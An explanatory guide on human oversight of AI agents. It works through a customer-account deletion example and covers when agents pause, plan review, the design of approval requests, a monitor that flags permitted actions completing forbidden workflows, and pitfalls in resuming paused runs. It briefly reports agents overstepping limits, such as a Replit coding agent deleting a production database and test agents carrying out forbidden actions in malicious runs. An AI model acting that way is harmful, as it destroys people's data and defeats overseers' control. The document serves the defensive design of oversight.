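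In simulated banking tests of the Agno framework, approvals went out of date before they were carried out. A person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the money, but the transfer still went ahead in all four test cases for each model. In other runs, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but the harness executed the old transfer before it processed the new message. The harness had paused correctly and the person had made a sensible decision, but the situation changed before the decision took effect. The same thing would happen in the account run if a customer renewed after the manager had approved the deletion list.

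Deng and colleagues' results also help a builder find the fault. If the model never requests an action that the person approved, the problem lies with the model or the text it received. If the model requests the action but it never runs, or an outdated version runs, the builder should look at how the harness schedules and resumes work. If the action happens after a rejection, the fault is probably in the path behind the "Reject" button. All four of the n8n workflows that went ahead after "Reject" contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them. One of the four followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved". The team chose its other test cases for their risk, so the figures from those cases don't show how common the faults are either.

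### When models ask and when people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the largest published dataset on these pauses. The dataset combines a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from companies that build their own agents on Claude with data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. To study the reasons for pauses, they sampled 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user.

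| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
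| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first four reasons in the left-hand column add up to 81 per cent, and in all four the person acts as a collaborator by supplying a preference, a fact or access. Only 11 per cent of the stops were requests for approval, which is a reviewer's decision. This may be because Claude Code's harness already asks for permission by default, so the model had less need to. Either way, a company that relies on the model to request approval is relying on something that models did fairly rarely in this sample.

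The right-hand column gives some idea of what the model missed. In almost a third of interruptions, people supplied context or corrections that Claude hadn't stopped to get. The 17 per cent about slowness fit Dhanorkar's interviews, in which developers said an unusually long run was one of the signs that made them look more closely.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions rose faster with complexity than their interruptions did. Anthropic takes the first result as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may have affected the numbers. A model that asked at random points in each task would also ask more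 often on long tasks than on short ones, so the count alone can't show good judgement.

As users gained experience, they more often switched off the pauses triggered by the system and more often interrupted Claude themselves. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. This makes sense, because someone who approves each action beforehand has little reason to interrupt it.

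Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be part of the explanation, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as the study acknowledges. Even among these users, about 91 per cent of turns ran without an interruption, and the data don't show whether somebody was watching those turns and saw nothing wrong, or wasn't watching at all. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so in most cases there was little to watch. The longest turns are more worrying. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

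In the wider sample of tool calls, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Overall, 80 per cent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If a builder could write a rule that matched exactly the irreversible calls, it would pause the agent 8 times in every 1,000 calls, which few people would find burdensome. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most changes are easy to undo. An agent that emails customers and deletes their accounts would make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

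Claude itself classified how complex the tasks were, why the pauses happened and whether a human was present. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude had sometimes classified a human as involved when none was, so the figures for involvement are upper limits. All the data come from one company's models, and the findings on interruptions come from one coding product.

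Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. More importantly, the study measures how people supervise agents, not how many harmful actions they stop. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that fewer interventions needn't mean worse work, but the data come from Anthropic's own staff working on code they could test, so they provide little evidence about the risk of letting an agent delete customer accounts unsupervised.

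The figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, and both the models and their users have changed since then. In a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic says that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. It also found that experts in the subject of the work recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. This supports giving the stop button to somebody who understands the customers, even if they know less about the software.

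### When the model rarely asks

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions, so results from Claude may not carry over to other models. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents that operate professional software through the screen, found that they asked much less often. It compared three arrangements on tasks in VSCode, a code editor. In the first, the agent worked alone. In the second, it had a tool for requesting help from an expert. In the third, an expert watched continuously, took over when the agent made a serious mistake, corrected the problem and then handed control back.

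| Model and task level | Success alone | With help the agent requested | With human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic operations | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5, complete tasks | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic operations | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete tasks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

On basic operations, neither model asked for help, although both failed at many of them. On complete tasks, GPT-5 asked 0.3 times per task on average, while the watching expert stepped in 2.9 times. *ProSoftArena* concludes that the models were poor at judging when they were in trouble.

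The table overstates the benefit of human-initiated pauses, however, because some of the improvement came from the expert doing part of the task during a takeover. The expert spent an average of 48 seconds per complete task this way with GPT-5 and 62 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL. Across all the software in the benchmark, a person needed about 83 seconds to do an entire task of this level. The recorded time also leaves out the time spent watching, and few companies could afford an expert who watches every step.

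The requests that the models did make may have been worthwhile. The percentages fit a set of 15 complete tasks, which would mean that GPT-5 made four or five requests and completed one more task than it did alone. By the same calculation, the expert intervened about 44 times, which led to seven more successes. The gain per request was therefore roughly the same as the gain per expert intervention. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, but they are consistent with *ProSoftArena*'s explanation that the models' main problem was asking too seldom. The test also covers only two models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A company can test its own agent by giving it a few tasks that it can't complete without help and counting how often it asks.

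### Combining rules and questions

Since rules and models miss different things, a company will usually want both. How much the combination helps depends on whether they miss the same calls. Suppose the account agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 need a person's decision. Rules in the harness pause 15 of the 20, and the model itself pauses 12. Some calls will be in both groups, so the combination may still miss some of the 20.

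The rules miss five calls, so the question is how many of those five the model catches.

| What the model does with the five calls that the rules miss | Calls caught in total | Calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches none of them | 15 | 5 |
| Catches them at its usual rate of 12 in 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Catches all of them | 20 | 0 |

The middle row assumes that the misses are independent, so the model is as likely to catch a call the rules missed as any other. It therefore catches 60 per cent of the five calls the rules missed, or three, which brings the total to 18. In the top row, all 12 of the model's questions concern calls that the rules would have paused anyway, so the model adds no coverage even though its questions are frequent and sensible.

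The true figure could fall anywhere in this range. The model and the rules are likely to overlap on calls like deleting 1,200 accounts, which looks dangerous to the model and is also the first thing somebody would write a rule about. This overlap pulls the total towards 15. Doubts about what "inactive" means pull it towards 20, because they are easy for a model to raise but hard to express as a rule. A company can find out by taking the calls that should have paused but that no rule covered, and counting how many the model asked about. It can't work this out from the model's total number of questions.

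Instructions to the model are therefore most useful for cases that rules can't cover. Telling the model to ask before every deletion adds little if the harness already blocks deletions. An instruction to ask whenever a customer's record contains a reason to keep the account would help more. For the account run, the company could put a rule on every route to deletion and rely on the model to ask about unusual customers.

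## Approving a plan before work starts

Once the agent has a plan but hasn't changed anything yet, a person can still correct the whole job at once. A plan review happens at this point and has four steps.

1. The agent investigates. The harness lets it use tools that only read, such as database queries, and withholds tools that change anything.
2. The agent writes a plan based on what it found.
3. The person edits the plan, sends it back with comments or approves it.
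4. The harness opens the permissions that the approved plan needs, and the agent starts work.

If the agent doesn't investigate first, its plan is mostly guesswork. An agent that has queried the customer database can report that 860 accounts qualify for closure, while one that hasn't can only propose to look for inactive accounts. The harness also has to distinguish reading data from changing it. A general tool for running commands can do both, so the harness should withhold it during the investigation or let it work only on a copy of the data.

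### Planning modes and requests for a plan

Either the harness or the model can pause work until a person approves the plan. In a planning mode, the harness refuses every tool call that would change something until the person approves. If the person instead gives the model an instruction such as "write a plan and wait for my approval", the model still has all its tools and can start work without waiting.

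An agent can also write a plan without pausing for approval. In the experiments in *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), an agent in a simulated household received a message instructing it to list each physical action it would take. The agent added the plan to the conversation and carried on without anyone approving it. A company can check whether its own agent's planning mode enforces a pause by asking the agent to change a harmless test record before anyone has approved a plan. If the mode does enforce one, the harness will block the call.

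The tools an agent regains when planning mode ends matter just as much. If approval switches them all back on, a manager who approves a plan to email customers also lets the agent delete customer records.

### What a reviewable plan contains

The person needs to see the steps in order, the data and systems each step touches, the agent's assumptions, which steps can't be undone, and when the agent will come back to them. Suppose the manager has already told the agent to leave out paying customers. The agent might then write either of these two versions of the plan.

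| | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Identify the inactive accounts | List accounts with no login in the website's login table for 12 months and no payment in that time. There are 860 today. Assumption: the table records every customer's logins |
| Back up | Back up their data | Copy the profiles and order histories to the archive, then compare the record counts. The copy can't restore a working account |
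| Notify | Notify the customers | Email the 860 customers using the attached text, then wait 30 days. Nobody can recall the emails |
| Delete | Delete the accounts | Remove anyone who has replied, paid or logged in, repeat the backup, then delete the rest. Deletion is permanent |
| Come back to the manager | (nothing) | If the record counts differ, if the list grows, and always before deletion |

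The manager knows that customers who use the company's phone app log in through a separate system. The website's table doesn't cover them, so some of the 860 may be using their accounts every day. In the good version, the manager can see the mistake because the first step names the table and states the assumption. An agent following the poor version might run the same query, but the manager couldn't see the mistake by reading the plan. The agent was also unlikely to ask about the app, since it had no reason to suspect a second login system existed.

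Writing assumptions down doesn't guarantee that anyone will question them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They were checking finished answers, so the result may not carry over to plans. Still, it is a reason to list only a few, specific assumptions, because a manager is more likely to notice and question a sentence about a login table when it stands alone than when it is buried in a page of caveats.

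### Approving a finished plan or writing it together

In co-planning, the person helps write the plan instead of only reacting to a finished one. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The model first checks whether the request is clear and, if it isn't, generates a clarifying question. It then writes a list of steps in ordinary language. The person can edit the steps directly, comment on them or ask for a new plan. The model updates the plan for the person to check, and execution starts only after the person presses or types "Accept".

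Co-planning lets users contribute knowledge that the agent might not think to ask for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's website sells the official one. The request was clear, so asking what the user wanted would not have helped.

The main numerical test of Magentic-UI used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and some programming. A second language model simulated the user.

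| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user who had extra information, including a human-written solution plan | 51.9% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of planning together, because the simulated user not only commented on the plan but also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when the agent had none. In the best arrangement, the final answer came from the simulated user on 18 per cent of questions, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. A simulated user who starts with a correct solution is also better informed than most managers. The agents ran on GPT-4o in April and May 2025, so the scores are out of date.

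Twelve people also used the prototype for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Four said the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it did not incorporate their changes. Since the model rewrites the plan after each edit, people need to check the new version before accepting it. Five found the plans wordy or said single steps contained several ideas.

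*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people keep changing the plan after work has started. It is a document editor in which a researcher and an agent share a list of steps for tasks such as a literature search. The researcher can take over a step, run the steps one at a time, correct a result and rewrite what comes next. In a lab study in late 2024, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same GPT-4o agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or general usefulness.

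The researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps and added 12, so they accepted most of the agent's steps as written. Feng, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they could also have compared Cocoa with a system that shows an editable plan before it starts. Without that comparison, the study doesn't show whether writing a plan together works better than approving a finished one, but it does show why someone might want to revise a plan after seeing the first results. In the account run, the manager could easily rerun the selection several times, but the selection has to be final before the first email goes out.

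### Whether people find the errors

A plan review protects the company only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. The largest test here, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), analysed how 248 online participants used an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and its plans for three of the tasks were flawed. Of the participants who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 per cent, depending on the task and group, said they didn't trust a flawed plan to produce the right outcome.

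Some of that trust was reasonable, because one of the flawed plans, for paying a credit card bill, still led to the correct result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs. The currency task is better evidence that people missed an error. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The task failed every time unless someone edited the plan, yet 80 to 89 per cent of those participants trusted it, even though a tutorial had explained the format.

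Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse on average. Across the six tasks, average plan quality was 3.8 out of 5 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it. The participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A manager who knows the customers also has more at stake, so the figures can't predict how well that manager would do. They do show that people can introduce errors when they edit a plan, and that reviewers can approve a plausible plan even when they have been taught the rule it breaks.

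*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study in which 13 people at an industry research lab had to repair GPT-4o plans that could contain errors and produce correct answers. Ten of the 13 preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running anything. But as the sessions went on, participants grew tired and began accepting plausible intermediate results that they would have checked earlier. Their task was to fix plans, so a manager who reads plans between meetings may well check less.

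Newer models probably write better plans than the models in these studies did, so reviewers have fewer errors to find. But that doesn't show that people have become better at finding the errors that remain.

### What an approved plan leaves unchecked

Even a correct plan doesn't determine the exact arguments of later tool calls. "Delete the rest" may be the right fourth step, but the list of account numbers the harness will act on doesn't exist yet when the manager approves the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the assistant's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but only 6 per cent of fully automatic runs succeeded, largely because the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could check and change each action, 23 per cent succeeded. Across all tasks with a high-quality plan, about a third of the runs failed.

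The agent will also learn things during the run that nobody knew when the plan was written. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that a permission prompt may appear only after the agent has formed its plan, and that a tool's state may become visible only after a successful call. In the account run, the agent might learn from the first batch of emails that 90 addresses no longer work. The plan calls for deleting customers 30 days after notifying them, but doesn't cover those who never got the notice.

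The agent may also drift from the plan. If the backup fails, for example, it might notify the customers anyway and return to the backup later. Or it may follow every step but do one badly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that 16 of the 31 completed attempts in the 12-person Magentic-UI sessions were wrong, although participants could edit the plan beforehand. When the task was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the relevant section, an error a reviewer couldn't have seen in the plan. The sessions had no comparison group without plan editing, so we don't know how many errors the editing prevented.

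### Keeping the run to the plan

One remedy is to require a new approval whenever the plan changes materially. In Magentic-UI, the user must approve any new plan made during the run, but the model judges whether a new plan is necessary. If the model departs from the old plan without judging that it needs a new one, the user has nothing to approve. A company can avoid relying on that judgement by defining material changes as ones the harness can check for, such as a new tool, a different database table, a skipped step or a longer list of accounts.

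Three of the Magentic-UI participants found it excessive to approve a plan again after requesting a change themselves. Showing them only what had changed would be quicker, but skipping approval altogether is risky because a model asked to fix one step may alter others. A study by He, Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,150 deliberately broken plans. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it changed up to 2.7 per cent of the steps that should have stayed the same, depending on the type of repair. Rewriting only a selected part left the other steps unchanged, but the structure of the repaired plan was on average further from the correct one than after a full rewrite. In maths plans with a missing step, rewriting only a part produced a correct final answer in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for a full rewrite.

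Another remedy is to turn the approved plan into limits that the harness enforces. For the notification step, the harness could allow only one email per customer, with the approved text, to addresses on the approved list. It could block the deletion tool until the 30 days are over and the manager has confirmed the final list. The harness can't reliably derive these limits from a sentence like "notify the customers", so the plan needs separate fields for the tool, the permitted targets and the maximum number of actions. If the model fills in those fields, the manager must approve them too, because otherwise the model is setting its own permissions. Such limits can stop an email to someone who isn't on the list, but not an email to someone who is on it only because the list came from the wrong login table.

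A builder can also have the harness repeat the plan to the model at intervals. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests eight arrangements with the coding agent SWE-agent, including such reminders. A reminder may help when the original plan is far back in a long conversation, but the model can still ignore it.

The third main remedy is to review the result as well as the plan. The coding agent Devin has checkpoints at the plan and at the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone can inspect before adding them to the main program. The second checkpoint can catch drift and poor work that the first could not, because the reviewer sees what the agent produced. In the account run, this works for the list of accounts and for unsent emails, but the manager has to check the deletion before it happens, as a specific call with the account numbers filled in.

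## Confirming critical actions

If the manager had to approve every tool call in the account run, most of the requests would be for harmless database queries. Someone has to decide beforehand which calls the harness should hold for approval, and the practical way is to go through the agent's tools one at a time.

### Deciding which actions need approval

1. List every tool the agent can call, including general ones that can do many different things.
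2. Rate each tool on four points: whether anyone can reverse what it does, whether its effects reach beyond the company's own systems, what a mistake would cost, and how sensitive the data is.
3. Give each tool a setting. *Allow* means that the harness runs the call without asking, *ask* means that it holds the call until a person decides, and *forbid* means that the agent can't make the call at all.

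One bad rating rules out an unlimited "allow". Averaging the four ratings would be a mistake, because a low cost doesn't make a permanent deletion reversible. "Ask" suits an action that the task needs and that an available person can judge. If either condition isn't met, the setting should be "forbid".

| Tool | Reversible? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Sensitivity | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
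| Query the customer database | Nothing to reverse | Internal | Low | High | Allow, for the tables the task needs |
| Copy accounts to the archive | Yes | Internal | Low | High | Allow, to the company's archive only |
| Draft an email | Yes | Internal | Low | Low | Allow |
| Send emails | No | Customers | Confused or angry customers | Medium | Ask, once for the text and the address list |
| Delete accounts | No | Customers | Lost business | High | Ask, for the final list |
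| Send files outside the company | No | Anyone | A data breach | High | Forbid |
| Run any database command | Depends on the command | Depends on the command | Up to the whole database | High | Forbid |

The first two tools handle personal data, so the agent can use them without asking only within a limit that the harness enforces. Even reading carries some risk, because whatever the agent reads can turn up later in something it writes. The last tool is rated by the worst command it could run. The company loses little by forbidding it, since the narrower tools above it cover everything in the plan.

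The rating also depends on where a tool runs. Deleting records is routine in a test database but can be disastrous in a live one. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes this to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

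Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on its cloud platform, recommends asking for confirmation only before actions with meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and data changes. "Data changes" is too broad for the account run, because the agent may correct hundreds of labels that anyone could change back. The four ratings separate these corrections from deletions.

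Tools that nobody has rated yet also need a setting. In the agent framework LangChain, a developer lists the tools that should trigger a pause, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*. Like the Strands hook, such a list misses any tool added later, so a company that uses one should update it whenever it adds a tool.

### Design choices in an approval request

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. They found runtime approval, where the agent stops during a run until a person allows or refuses an action, in 15 of the 21 systems. Only limits on what an agent can access were more common, appearing in 16. The researchers divide approval into several design choices, five of which matter most for writing an approval request.

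| Design choice | Options in the survey | For the account deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or call, a batch, a plan, a set of file changes, or wider permissions for the agent | One delete call |
| How much one approval covers | One command, one tool call, a whole plan or a whole session | This list of accounts and no other |
| What triggers the request | Every action, a step outside a restricted environment, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, the user's own rules, or the agent's low confidence | Every call to the deletion tool |
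| How the person can respond | Allow or deny, allow and remember the answer, edit the action, or add comments | Delete, change the list, or refuse with a reason |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, the command with an explanation of the risk, the changes to a file, a plan, or a summary that opens into detail | A summary with the full list behind it |

The choices affect one another. A manager can reasonably approve all archive copies for a session after seeing one line of text, but needs much more information to approve a permanent deletion.

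Wang and colleagues found that products often get this combination wrong. Products use the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, for file edits and plans. Requests to run a command are far more common, but they usually show only the command, on one line. Wang and colleagues describe the information in these requests as the shallowest, though they also report that ChatGPT's Actions feature and the agent Manus show even less, asking by default whether to allow an action without giving any context. A programmer can read a raw command, but the head of sales probably can't.

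They treat the 15 systems as evidence that human approval works better than leaving the decision to another model, because companies with a lot of deployment experience arrived at it independently. This puts too much weight on adoption. An approval box is easy to build, and a system counted towards the 15 if it offered any such mechanism, even one that users can switch off. The survey is good evidence of what companies offer, but it relied on public documentation and didn't test whether anyone using these products caught a bad action, so it is weak evidence of how well approval protects people.

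### A poor and a good request for the same deletion

Suppose that checking app logins has cut the closure list from 860 customers to 700. The agent has emailed them and waited 30 days, and now calls the deletion tool. A typical one-line request would look like this:

> Allow `delete_accounts(list="closure_v3")`? (y/n)

The manager can't tell from this how many accounts are on the list, how they got there or whether anyone can restore them. A good request for the same call would contain the following.

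| Part of the request | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete 571 accounts from the live customer database |
| Effect | These customers lose their logins and order histories. Nobody can restore a working account |
| Your instruction | "Close inactive accounts, but keep anyone who pays" |
| How the list came about | No payment, and no login by website or app, for 12 months. Of the 700 customers emailed, 39 have since replied, paid or logged in, and 90 emails bounced. The list leaves out both groups |
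| Details to check | The full list, the 20 largest customers on it, and today's backup report (571 of 571 records copied) |
| Possible answers | Delete these 571, change the list, or refuse. Without an answer by 5 p.m. on Friday, the accounts stay |

Ordinary code in the harness should fill in the confirmation request's action, counts and backup report from the company's records. If the model writes them, the manager is checking the agent's work against the agent's description of it. The model can still add its reasons if the request labels them as the model's.

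Each request of this kind takes a developer some time to design, because the useful details differ from tool to tool. That is manageable when only two tools are set to "ask". With 30, the company would probably use one-line prompts instead, which is another reason to rate the tools strictly.

### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

A request can describe its action perfectly and still leave out what the manager needs to know, because the harm may come from how that action combines with earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent has permission to send files, the auditor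 is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

The account run can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company never drops an entire reseller without asking the sales director. The agent requests deletions in small groups as the notice periods end, and the manager checks and approves each group. After the fifth approval, every customer of one reseller is gone, although no single request showed this. The harness could have prevented this by showing a running total of deletions for each reseller in each request.

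Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen to make such combinations visible. It relies on a monitor that records what the agent's tools did and which sources went into each file. If the agent writes a file after reading three documents, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing material from all three. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the records are incomplete, unknown.

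The screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states its combined effect in a sentence or two, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The person can open the records behind that statement. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the person has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

In the user study, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

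| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

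Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organising the facts around the action's effect was associated with a further drop of about 8 percentage points in unsafe approvals, but with only 20 people per screen, the plausible range after adjustment ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved just as many with the new screen as with the log (7 of 30 in each case). A single statement of the effect may leave out too much in those cases.

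Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, so a manager who knows the customers might do better. But half the requests they saw were unsafe, and a manager who gets one unsafe request in several hundred has less reason to stay alert.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without people, as a gate that blocked every action it classed as a violation or unknown. They ran two small open models through 120 malicious runs each. With every request approved automatically, the models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 runs. With the gate, they did so in 6 and 7. The gate also slightly reduced the legitimate work completed. One model completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104, and the other completed 106 instead of 110.

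In a separate test of detection, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed its memory of those steps, it caught 16. This is the paper's clearest evidence that judging calls one at a time isn't enough. The monitor also needs complete records, because it caught only 51 violations when part of them was missing. A company whose agent works through several outside services may not have complete records.

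A monitor of this kind could block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest this division but haven't tested it. They also haven't tested what people do when the statement of the effect is wrong. A confident but mistaken statement could make a reviewer less careful than a plain log would.

### Pausing and resuming safely

An answer may arrive seconds or days after the request, and the harness has to connect it to the right action and to a situation that may have changed. A safe pause has six parts:

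1. Save the state of the run.
2. Show the person the exact action.
3. Record the decision.
4. Check that the situation has not changed.
5. Run only what the person approved.
6. Refuse the action if nobody answers in time.

Saving the state means writing it to a database, because a server restart would erase a copy kept only in the program's memory. LangGraph, the part of LangChain that runs an agent's steps and saves its progress, supports both methods, but LangChain advises using a database in production.

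The record should connect the proposal, the decision and the result. The Agent User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI), a standard for messages between an agent and an application that Strands Agents can use, links all three through the identifier of the original tool call. If the manager takes ten accounts off the list, the records show what the agent proposed, what the manager changed and what the harness deleted. Cloudflare's sample record includes the decision, the person, the time and the reason, but not the details of the action, so an auditor would have to look elsewhere to find out what the person approved.

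LangChain advises developers to reread outside information, such as prices and stock levels, before acting on an approval that arrives after a long pause. In the account run, the harness would check for new logins and payments just before the deletion. If a customer has come back, the harness can drop that account from the list, because the manager agreed to delete inactive customers and this one is active again. It must not add an account without asking the manager again.

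The harness has to store the 571 account numbers themselves so that it deletes only the accounts the manager approved. If it stored an instruction to delete every account marked inactive, the instruction might match 600 accounts by the time it ran.

A request also needs a deadline, and frameworks don't always set one. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a limit. In Cloudflare's example, the harness sends a reminder after 4 hours and alerts a manager after 24. In AG-UI, a request can have an expiry time, and an answer that arrives after it produces an error instead of running the action.

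Developers also have to handle the approval deadline correctly in code. Cloudflare's basic example waits up to seven days for approval of an expense, then processes the expense without checking that an approval came back. A later example on the same page does check, and treats an empty answer as an expired request. If the wait ends with an empty answer, code copied from the basic example alone would process expenses that nobody had approved. A company can check how its own code behaves by leaving a test request unanswered until the deadline passes.

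### Approve, edit, reject or respond

LangChain's approval software lets a person answer in four ways, and a developer chooses which of them each tool accepts.

- *Approve* runs the call as the agent proposed it.
- *Edit* changes the details of the call and then runs it.
- *Reject* skips the call and tells the model that a person refused it, with a reason if the person gave one.
- *Respond* skips the call and gives the model the person's message as if the tool had returned it.

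The last two are easy to confuse. "Respond" is meant for question tools such as `ask_user`, and the model receives the message as a successful result. If the manager uses "respond" to answer a delete call with "not these customers", the accounts stay, but the model may assume they were deleted and tell the customers that their accounts are closed. LangChain therefore warns against using "respond" to refuse an action. The simplest protection is not to offer "respond" for the deletion tool.

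Editing can confuse the model too, because the conversation still contains the call it originally wrote. By default, LangChain adds a note saying that a reviewer replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not repeat the original. The documentation recommends keeping edits small, since a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. Removing ten accounts from the list is a reasonable edit. If the manager wants a different definition of "inactive", it is better to reject the call, explain the new definition, and wait for a new list.

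A rejection should also tell the agent what to do next. LangChain's default message tells the model that the tool did not run and not to retry the same call unless the user asks. For the deletion, the manager might add "keep all these accounts and finish the run" or "remove the resellers and ask me again".

### Separate and batched requests

A model can propose several actions in one reply. In LangChain's batched mode, the harness collects the actions that need approval into one request, and the person's application returns a list of answers in the same order. In the separate mode, the harness makes a request with its own identifier for each of these actions. LangChain recommends the separate mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

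Without identifiers, an application that sorts a batch of actions differently on screen could return the answers in the wrong order and attach "approve" to an action that the manager rejected. But a batch lets the manager see related actions together, which helps with the cumulative problems described above. An application can offer both advantages by showing the requests on one screen and returning each answer under its own identifier.

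Separate requests also let the manager answer in any order, and each tool runs once the manager approves it. If the agent proposes the backup and the deletion in the same reply and the manager approves the deletion first, the accounts would be deleted before they were backed up. The deletion tool should therefore check that the backup is complete before it deletes anything.

Sending several separate answers together can cause tools to run twice. LangChain warns that if one answer is invalid, for example because an edit leaves out a required detail, the tools for the other answers can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. If someone then answers those requests again, the tools will run again. The application should check every answer before sending the group, or send the answers one at a time.

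AG-UI is stricter and requires the application to answer all open requests at once. The manager can't approve the backup today and decide on the deletion tomorrow unless the agent asks about them at different times.

### Code that runs twice

LangGraph divides a workflow into steps called nodes. When the workflow pauses for a person's answer, it later resumes from the start of the node that contained the pause, not from the line where it stopped. LangChain states that any code before the pause in that node will run again.

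A developer might write a single node that emails the customers, asks the manager to approve deleting the accounts, and then deletes them.

1. The node sends 700 emails.
2. It reaches the approval request, and LangGraph saves the state and stops.
3. The manager approves.
4. LangGraph starts the node again, and it sends the same 700 emails a second time.
5. It reaches the approval request again, finds the manager's answer and deletes the accounts.

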